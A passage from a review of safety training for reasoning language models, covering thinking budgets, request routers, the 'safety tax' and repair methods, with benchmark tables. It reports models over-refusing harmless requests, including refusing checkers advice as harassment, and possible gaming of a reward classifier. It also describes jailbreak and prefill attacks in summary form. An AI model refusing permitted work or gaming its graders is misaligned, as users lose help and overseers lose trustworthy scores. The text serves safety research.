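A model can also think more about a task without thinking more about safety. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B harmful requests with three levels of disguise and measured how much of each reasoning trace concerned safety.

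| Level of disguise | Average trace | Safety share when refusing | Safety share when complying | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, least complex | 371 tokens | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| 2 | 712 tokens | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| 3, most complex | 1,096 tokens | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

The model's traces tripled in length as the disguises became more complex, but it spent most of the extra tokens on carrying out the requests. The share of the traces about safety shrank, and harmful answers became over six times as common.

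Wei and colleagues conclude that safety reasoning has to grow with the complexity of the attack. They also prove that, in a simplified model where a prompt mixes one harmful idea with k harmless ones, the number of safety steps needed to refuse grows at least in proportion to k. The experiment is weaker support, because a model that has decided to refuse has no task left to plan, so a larger share of its trace will be about safety whether or not the safety reasoning caused the refusal.

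Models are not always safe without thinking, even when a request is plainly harmful. Li and colleagues attacked 32 models by writing the beginning of a harmful response for them to continue. On a set of plainly harmful requests, GPT-OSS-120B complied 35.2% of the time in its fast mode and never when thinking was on. Gao and colleagues found that which mode was safer depended on model size, so a rule for choosing between them may work for one model and be wrong for another.

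### Learning to think longer about ambiguous requests

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model, to reason about safety. They call their method TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety).

They first fine-tuned it briefly on DeepSeek-R1's traces for 1,000 harmful prompts. The traces did not all have to be safe, because the purpose was to give the model varied reasoning for RL to build on. A longer first stage made the model's responses less varied and led to worse results after RL.

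The RL stage used 2,000 prompts of three kinds: harmful, ordinary harmless, and ambiguous, meaning harmless requests that look harmful. The rewards were:

- For a harmful prompt, OpenAI's moderation tool scores the answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. An answer that scores 0.3 for violence therefore earns 0.7.
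- For a harmless or ambiguous prompt, a general reward model scores how well the answer does the task, also from 0 to 1.
- A response without properly placed thinking markers earns nothing.

None of these rewards includes a term for length. The researchers attribute the adaptive behaviour to the mixture of prompts. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the model could earn almost the full reward by refusing everything, and its responses shrank to about 350 tokens. When the training also includes ambiguous prompts, the model can't do well on both kinds by refusing everything or answering everything. It has to tell them apart, and reasoning can help with that. Responses did become longer as the researchers added harmless prompts.

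On a separate collection of risky requests, the model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts used an average of 290 thinking tokens for hate speech and 457 for advice that needs a qualified professional. It refused one hateful prompt after a brief check. For a question about removing a car's driver-assistance system, its reasoning covered the law, the need for a mechanic and the user's possible reasons.

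Part of the longer trace may be planning for a longer answer rather than deliberation about risk. The average answer grew from 165 tokens for hate speech to 609 for advice, a larger increase than in the trace.

TARS had a better trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests than SFT, preference training or RL without reasoning, all starting from the same prompts. Because RL without reasoning used the same reward model, its worse result suggests that the reasoning traces helped. When another language model kept rewriting harmful requests to get past the defences, the TARS model resisted 94% of the time if its response had a complete trace, compared with 73% for the SFT version. But Kim and colleagues did not compare the TARS model with a copy that always thinks for the same number of tokens, so there is better evidence that reasoning about safety helps than that varying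 the length of the reasoning does.

Some of the improvement also appeared before either model wrote anything. At that point, the TARS model's activations separated attacks from ambiguous prompts more widely than those of the model trained by RL without reasoning.

### Setting the safety budget by risk

RAPO controls the safety part of the trace more directly. Wei and colleagues train the model to begin every trace with a paragraph about risk. A second language model rates the request as explicit, indirect or complex, then rewards the paragraph if its level of detail suits that rating and penalizes it for too much or too little. A separate reward favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On a distilled DeepSeek model, this training cut the rate of harmful answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests from 68.7% to 5.6%.

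Ri and colleagues found a bigger drawback when they also tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO reduced harmful answers from 70.6% to 17.7% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 49.9% on a difficult test. The model did become more discriminating, since answers to harmful requests fell by three quarters and answers to harmless ones by about a third. Matching safety reasoning to risk can help, but the same method increased both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests in Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

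### What a router could gain

A developer could leave the model unchanged and use a router to decide which requests get a reasoning trace. QwQ-32B's scores again show how much this might achieve, assuming thinking should be on for MMLU-Pro's questions and off for WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

| Rule | MMLU-Pro accuracy | WildJailbreak refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Always think | 72.94% | 10.65% |
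| Never think | 48.24% | 59.65% |
| Perfect router | 72.94% | 59.65% |
| Router wrong 20% of the time on each set | 68.00% | 49.85% |

The last row assumes that errors fall at random within each set. Even with this imperfect router, the model refuses nearly five times as many disguised requests as it does when it always thinks, though its accuracy is 5 points lower. With a perfect router, the model would still answer about 40% of the disguised requests, because it answers those even with an empty trace.

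Assuming independent errors is too optimistic, because disguised harmful requests are written to look harmless. Suppose half of the harmful requests are plain and half are disguised, and the router misses 2% of the plain ones and 38% of the disguised ones. Its average error is still 20%, but the refusal rate on WildJailbreak falls to about 41%. Routing plain requests accurately adds very few refusals, because QwQ-32B already refuses nearly all of them with a full trace.

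Attackers can also keep rewriting a request until it gets through, then share the wording. False alarms would probably be concentrated in legitimate questions about medicine, chemistry or computer security, where a model without a trace may also refuse too readily. MMLU-Pro accuracy would not reveal those unnecessary refusals.

In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence of uneven errors. They attached a small classifier to chat models to sort requests into harmful, benign and uncertain. The classifier reliably separated ordinary tasks from explicit threats, but it put most sophisticated jailbreaks in the uncertain group. When attackers supplied the beginning of a harmful response, it classified many cases as benign.

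The system therefore sends even "benign" requests to a copy of the model with extra safety training. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one version of the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time with no defence, 38.0% with the system but without the safer copy, and 3.3% with the full system. Using the safer copy for every request, with no router, lowered the success rate to 0.6%, but the full system did better against several other attacks. Fang and colleagues tested models that do not write reasoning traces, so their results are evidence about routing errors, not thinking budgets.

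### Should the router think?

A router could itself be a reasoning model. In *Reasoning's Razor* (EACL 2026), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues tested whether thinking helps language models classify text as safe or unsafe. They scored each text by the probability of the label "Unsafe", then raised the threshold until the classifier flagged no more than 1% of safe texts. The last two columns give the share of unsafe texts it still caught.

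| Classifier | Accuracy, thinking | Accuracy, no thinking | Caught, thinking | Caught, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |

Thinking slightly improved ordinary accuracy but made all three classifiers much worse when false alarms had to be rare, because reasoning pushes the scores towards 0 or 1 even when the conclusion is wrong. For one harmless request, a video script about making money with AI tools, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Such mistakes score as high as real threats, so no threshold can separate the two. Without thinking, mistakes more often had intermediate scores.

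These averages include texts written by models as well as users' requests, and a router receives only the requests. But in a separate test of QwQ-32B on four collections of requests, the version without thinking again caught more in every collection. On the WildGuard requests, for instance, it caught 54.1%, compared with 33.4% with thinking.

Low false-alarm rates matter because most requests are harmless. At its default threshold, the fine-tuned classifier with thinking flags 15.3% of safe texts. If 100 out of 100,000 requests were harmful, it would catch about 77 of them and wrongly flag over 15,000 harmless ones. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless requests, it would catch 14 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Without thinking, it would catch 40 at the same limit.

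How strict the limit on false alarms has to be depends on what the router does. If it blocks requests, every false alarm denies someone an answer. A developer might accept more false alarms if the router only turns thinking off, because the person still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. At a 5% limit, the fine-tuned classifier with thinking caught 46.0%. The disadvantage of thinking generally shrank as the limit rose.

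The evidence favours a quick first check that uses no thinking. One candidate for this check is the early refusal signal that Ri and colleagues read from models' activations. But this signal predicts what the model will do, so a router built on it would tend to repeat the model's mistakes.

Chegini and colleagues also tried averaging the scores with and without thinking. They tested this on a related task, detecting answers that a source text does not support. With the averaged score, QwQ-32B caught 58.0% of these answers at the 1% limit, compared with 51.8% without thinking and 39.2% with it. Even if averaging also helped with routing, the classifier would have to think about every request, which would use up some or all of the tokens that routing saves.

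## Can training prevent or repair the losses?

Developers can also change the weights, either by preserving refusals during reasoning training or by restoring them afterwards. Restoring them is easy, but it can damage the model's reasoning or make it refuse harmless requests. Some methods from 2026 have cut the reasoning loss to a few points or less, but there has been less progress on over-refusal.

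### The safety tax

The reasoning ability that a model loses through safety training is called the safety tax, after the paper *Safety Tax*, which fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples of two kinds. In DirectRefusal, a dataset built for the paper, each harmful request comes with a short, fixed reasoning trace and a refusal. The other examples came from SafeChain, a training set by Jiang and colleagues in which a distilled DeepSeek model reasons at length before it responds.

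The table shows the share of harmful answers to 1,000 requests from a collection called BeaverTails, and average accuracy on AIME, GPQA and MATH500.

| Version | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parent chat model | 16.7% | 40.76% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.40% |
| s1.1-32B with short fixed refusals | 0.8% | 32.49% |
| s1.1-32B with long reasoned refusals | 30.8% | 56.31% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. Training on long refusals lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave almost twice as many harmful answers as that chat model.

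After training on the long SafeChain refusals, LIMO-32B, another model distilled from the same parent, was no safer. Its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, and its GPQA score fell from 49.49 to 41.41. With the same training, DeepSeek's 32B distilled model lost only one point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model, so the researchers suggested that safety data may do less damage when it resembles the model's own output.

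The study did not measure over-refusal, and some of its "harmful" requests are mild. One asks for the Spanish equivalent of "the f word". Before training on the long refusals, s1.1-32B found the word after more than 700 words of thinking. After the training, it still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the 7B version of s1.1 for over-refusal. After training on the short refusals, the model answered only 49.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 100%. Much of the apparent safety gain may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

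### Adding safety examples to the reasoning data

Yong and Bach tried to prevent the loss instead of repairing it. They added 50 STAR-1 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B, then trained the original chat model on the mixture. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 80.2% for the ordinary s1.1-7B, and its scores on GPQA and MATH500 held up. A Llama model trained the same way gave harmful answers to 8.1% of the requests, compared with 81.7% without the safety examples.

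The protection was weaker against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, harmful answers fell from 90.7% to 19.7% in the Qwen-based model and from 94.1% to 24.6% in the Llama model. Training the Llama model on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples gave a similar rate of 21.4%. Yong and Bach suggest that the training data needs to include disguised requests, since adding more undisguised ones helps little.

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues trained the finished s1.1-7B on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples, and its average reasoning score fell from 57.8 to 40.7. Yong and Bach may have avoided such a loss because their mixture contained 20 reasoning examples for every safety example, so the model was still being trained on mathematics as it learned to refuse. But they also used far fewer safety examples, so the two studies don't show whether the timing or the amount of safety training mattered more.

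Yong and Bach's main tests covered reasoning and harmful answers, but not over-refusal. This gap is important because training on a few examples can make a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten harmful requests from STAR-1, its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.2%, but it then answered only 30.2% of XSTest's harmless requests.

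### Penalizing movement along the safety direction

Zhu and colleagues tried to protect refusals without any safety examples. They had found that reasoning training moved some models' activations along the safety direction, which separates refusing from complying. Their safety-direction penalty makes such movement costly during training:

loss = ordinary SFT loss + γ × average of (displacement)² over the chosen layers

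The displacement is how far a layer's activations have moved along the safety direction since training began, and γ was 0.5. Squaring the displacement keeps opposite movements from cancelling out. Displacements of +3 and −3 in two layers average to zero, but their squares average 9. The penalty also discourages movement towards refusing, which might help limit over-refusal.

The researchers chose the layers by comparing how much ordinary reasoning training had changed each layer's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They picked the group where the change was most specific to harmful requests, which was layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 20 to 26 in Qwen2.5-3B.

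Penalizing displacement in chosen layers worked immediately in the 7B model but not in the 3B model. Displacement in the 3B model's chosen layers fell almost to zero, but its safety did not recover because later layers drifted as far as they had without the penalty. Each layer adds to the activations it receives, so unpenalized layers can still learn the shift that the penalty suppresses elsewhere. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 restored the 3B model's safety. Penalizing every layer is risky, though, because the 7B model became less safe when the researchers extended its penalty to layers where the change was not specific to harmful requests.

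The table shows the parent model, the model after ordinary reasoning training, and the model trained with the final version of the penalty.

| Model | HEx-PHI harmful answers | SafetyBench accuracy | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, parent | 10.0% | 69.1 | 29.7 | 4.2 |
| 3B, ordinary training | 20.3% | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 |
| 3B, with penalty | 10.0% | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.8 |
| 7B, parent | 13.3% | 79.5 | 33.3 | 10.4 |
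| 7B, ordinary training | 25.3% | 76.5 | 35.7 | 10.8 |
| 7B, with penalty | 11.3% | 79.4 | 31.3 | 15.0 |

Both models regained their parents' level of safety but scored slightly lower than their parents on GPQA. Ordinary training had hardly improved these models' reasoning either, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would still work, or how much it would reduce performance, in a model that gains as much from reasoning training as s1.1-32B did.

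### A harm check inside the trace

In a reasoning trace, a model usually restates the problem and then solves it. In, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* that this structure is the root cause of harmful answers. Their method, AltTrain, teaches the model to restate the request in a sentence, then write whether it thinks the request is harmful and why. If it judges the request harmful, it stops thinking and refuses. Otherwise it reasons as usual.

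The training set has about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests. GPT-4o wrote the harm assessments, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rest of the reasoning. Training an 8B model takes about an hour on one graphics card.

The table shows results before and after training. The harmful-answer figures are averages over plain requests and several kinds of jailbreak. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model refused. The reasoning figures are averages over mathematics and coding tests.

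| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 69.8% → 4.5% | 2.0% → 69.6% | 36.1 → 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.2% → 14.3% | 0% → 31.6% | 72.6 → 69.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.5% → 4.8% | 0.4% → 14.0% | 58.1 → 59.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 78.8% → 6.4% | 0.8% → 20.8% | 74.4 → 74.6 |
| s1-14B | 89.7% → 6.7% | 0% → 14.0% | 65.9 → 64.8 |

These models showed little or no safety tax, but all of them refused many more harmless requests. A larger training set reduced these refusals. With 3,000 examples, over-refusal was only 2.4% in both the 7B and 8B models, and the rate of harmful answers stayed low (10.4% for the 7B model and 4.7% for the 8B).

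The mix of harmful and harmless examples in the training set also strongly affects which requests the models refuse. When all 1,000 examples were harmful, both models refused about 84% of harmless requests. When half were harmless, the models refused at most 2% of harmless requests but answered over 73% of harmful ones. A developer using this method would have to tune the mix for each model.

The harm check explains only part of the improvement. Without it, the 7B model's rate of harmful answers rose from 14.3% to 31.5%, still far below the original 82.2%. Much of the benefit apparently comes from training on refusals, whether or not the trace contains an explicit judgement.

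### Refusals in the model's own words

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, had each model write its own safety examples. They placed an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request was harmful and it should refuse. The model then wrote a trace and a refusal, and Llama Guard filtered out unsafe responses. The model answered harmless requests without the instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these responses, leaving out the instruction so that the model would learn to refuse without it.

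The table shows some of the results before and after training. The reasoning column averages four mathematics and science tests.

| Model | HarmBench harmful | WildJailbreak harmful | XSTest over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.44% → 40.37% | 52.80% → 37.95% | 5.20% → 6.40% | 44.95 → 43.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.05% → 9.14% | 38.35% → 7.35% | 0.40% → 1.20% | 76.08 → 78.42 |
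| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.98% → 40.20% | 53.15% → 35.40% | 1.20% → 0.40% | 69.18 → 69.61 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.33% → 27.08% | 49.70% → 21.15% | 0.40% → 1.60% | 67.68 → 67.57 |

The method worked best on the larger Qwen3 models, which already had safety training. DeepSeek's distilled models started from base models and probably had less safety behaviour to draw on. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for models without earlier safety training. The low over-refusal rates also depend on an easy test. When Ri and colleagues used harder harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 6.0% to 44.6%.

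Xie and colleagues instead start with an existing safety dataset and have the model rephrase each trace and refusal in its own words. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, keeps the original if the new version is far too long or contains comments about the rewriting task.

They compared training on the original and rewritten data, mostly in s1.1-7B. One of the datasets, R1-ACT, is an earlier one by the same four researchers as AltTrain and has the same three-part structure. Each cell below shows average reasoning accuracy, then the average share of safe responses.

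| Model and safety data | Before | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, short fixed refusals | 57.8 / 38.3 | 18.5 / 99.5 | 48.7 / 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 40.7 / 98.4 | 44.1 / 98.1 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 / 38.3 | 21.1 / 98.4 | 42.3 / 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B, short fixed refusals | 68.4 / 27.6 | 47.0 / 97.0 | 60.1 / 93.9 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the reasoning that the 7B model lost when trained on the short refusals, but only a fifth of what it lost when trained on STAR-1. Xie and colleagues reported over-refusal only for the original datasets, so it is unclear whether rewriting also makes refusals more selective.

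### Why familiar data costs less

Safety examples written by another model can cause forgetting, just as distilled mathematics can, because much of what the model learns from them is unfamiliar wording unrelated to the decision to refuse. If the model wrote the examples itself, training can mainly affect its decisions to refuse and leave its other behavior alone.

Lee and colleagues make this precise with the KL divergence of the training target from the original model. Suppose a share α of a model's responses to some request are safe. For any target that contains only safe responses:

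KL(target‖model) = −ln α + KL(target‖model's own safe responses)

The first term is unavoidable. If 10% of the model's responses are safe, it is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The second term is zero only if the target keeps the model's own safe responses in their original proportions, so a teacher that produces them in different proportions adds to the total. ThinkSafe's instruction also changes the proportions somewhat, so the total for its refusals is close to the minimum only if this change is small.

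Training the model on its own safe responses, collected without the instruction, worked badly. The researchers kept a request only if all five sampled responses were safe, so most of the requests they kept were ones the model already handled well. In Qwen3-8B, the average of the three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate was 19.6% before this training and 21.3% after it, compared with 4.5% with ThinkSafe.

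Lee and colleagues provide good evidence that the source of the safety data matters. Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning score fell by less than one point when they trained it on its own safety examples, but by 22.6 points when they used examples that a DeepSeek model of similar size had generated from the same kind of instruction.

Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of rewriting. With 600 training examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. The trained model's answers to mathematics problems also became more like the original model's. This is weaker evidence, because a model that can no longer solve the problems will naturally write different answers.

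Unfamiliar data does not always cause a loss, though. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, training on STAR-1 raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning average from 76.08 to 78.59. Training settings also matter. R1-ACT greatly damaged s1.1-7B when Xie and colleagues updated all the model's weights, while very similar data did little damage to the s1 models in the AltTrain study.

Xie and colleagues also tried QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With rewritten refusals, s1.1-7B's safety score rose to 98.7% and its reasoning average rose slightly, to 59.2, so a safety tax is avoidable in at least one model. It's unclear whether rewriting was the reason, because the matching run with original refusals seems to have taught the model almost nothing. Its scores on all three safety tests were the same as before the training.

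### Reinforcement learning with safety rewards

A model that has memorized safety rules may apply them too readily. When someone asked how to beat his wife at checkers, a model trained on STAR-1 data connected the question to harassment and refused. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave Qwen3 models a tool for looking up 107 safety rules. The model with this tool consulted the rules, identified the question as being about a board game and gave some tips.

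The researchers first trained the models on about 3,500 examples, some with a rule lookup and some without. They then used RL to reward safe responses to harmful requests and helpful responses to harmless ones. Ordinary RL made the models look up rules increasingly often. When the researchers subtracted as little as 0.1 from the reward for lookups on harmless but sensitive requests, a 4B model stopped looking up rules for such requests within 50 steps.

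They solved this by giving more weight to whichever choice was rarer among a model's attempts at a request. Within set limits, each attempt's advantage is multiplied by:

weight = √(G ÷ N) ÷ average of √(G ÷ N) over the group

G is the number of attempts, and N is the number that made the same choice about whether to use the tool. If 12 of 16 attempts used it, each of those 12 would get a weight of about 0.85, and each of the other four would get about 1.46. With this weighting, lookups were about 10 percentage points less frequent by the end of training than with ordinary RL.

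| Model | Safe responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.66% → 98.87% | 6.04% → 6.00% | 80.20 → 79.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.90% → 98.98% | 5.07% → 4.33% | 83.24 → 80.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.82% → 98.64% | 5.89% → 5.84% | 84.86 → 82.95 |

These averages are probably too favourable. The same safety classifier supplied rewards during training and graded the final tests, so the models may have learned what that classifier scores highly. The baseline for the reasoning comparison is untrained models that already had the tool, so the comparison leaves out any loss caused by the tool itself.

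Over-refusal also improved on only one of the five tests. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 15.09% to 5.23% on OR-Bench-Hard, which comes from the same collection as the harmless training requests. It rose on the other four tests, for example from 3.20% to 5.60% on XSTest.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent the safety tax at each training step. Its RL uses four safety rewards, which are given for assessing the request in the trace, keeping both the trace and the answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering useful advice along with a refusal. The model trains on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks at the same time.

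At each step, the software computes one gradient for safety (g_s) and one for reasoning (g_r). A gradient lists how the training objective changes with each weight. If the two conflict, the software removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning:

adjusted g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) ÷ |g_r|²] × g_r

With only two weights, the safety gradient g_s might be (−1, 2) and the reasoning gradient g_r might be (1, 0). Their dot product is −1, so the adjusted safety gradient is (0, 2), which no longer works against reasoning. The guarantee against harming reasoning is only approximate for training steps of ordinary size, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

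In DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, the average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while the average for mathematics, code and general knowledge fell from 65.50 to 64.82. The score on one coding test in that average fell from 39.76 to 33.73. Training without the gradient adjustment lowered the MATH500 score from 93.06 to 90.60 and the coding score by another point, so the adjustment made a modest difference.

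Over-refusal was a bigger problem, rising from 4.67% to 47.67%. It rose only to 22.33% when the researchers added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, but that version was also slightly less safe, with 95.6% safe responses on WildJailbreak instead of 98.4%. The 7B safety scores in the paper's main comparison match those of the version trained without the added requests.

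Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On a test of safety reasoning, the share of safe answers rose from 94.63% to 98.80%. The score for the reasoning behind those answers rose much more, from 37.98 to 72.99. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by about a point.

### Training compared with thinking budgets

All these repairs change the weights, so a developer makes them once and they apply to every later request. They require access to the weights or to a provider's training service. A thinking budget needs neither and is easy to reverse, but it can only bring out refusals the model can still produce.

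Training can also change how much a model thinks. AltTrain's models averaged 69 tokens per query in the researchers' efficiency test because they stop as soon as they classify a request as harmful. With the safety-direction penalty, Zhu and colleagues' 7B model wrote fewer long traces for harmful requests. TARS trained a model to think longer about ambiguous requests. Such training can provide some of the effect of an adaptive budget without a separate router.

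A repair that depends on the reasoning trace could work badly with a thinking budget. AltTrain, ThinkSafe and SAVeR² teach a model to assess the request while it thinks, which it cannot do when the trace is empty. GPT-OSS-120B, which learned to apply safety policies in its trace, was much easier to attack in its fast mode. The safety-direction penalty may work better with a budget because it acts directly on the activations and does not need a written safety check.

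An experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that reasoning helps models learn to refuse. They removed the reasoning traces from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept them for harmless requests. In DeepSeek's 8B distilled model, the average of the harmful-answer and over-refusal rates rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and the average reasoning score fell from 67.57 to 64.1. Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer without the traces, though its reasoning also got worse.

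The main experiments behind these repairs did not test the repaired models at different thinking budgets, so they don't show how well repairs and budgets work together. A successful repair leaves fewer harmful answers for a budget to prevent. Yong and Bach's repaired s1.1-7B gave harmful answers to 4.9% of StrongREJECT's requests, so emptying its trace could prevent harmful answers to at most that 4.9%. Emptying the trace could still make the model lose much of its accuracy on ordinary questions, as it did for most of the models Zhao and colleagues tested. A budget might help more on disguised requests, where the repaired model still failed about a fifth of the time.

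These repairs also mostly target refusals, and their main tests do not include exact instruction following. RL on a model's own answers has generally preserved that skill much better than distillation, and DeepSeek-R1's final round of RL, which used broader rewards, improved it. The training method and the range of rewards therefore look more promising than safety data alone for preventing or repairing losses in instruction following.
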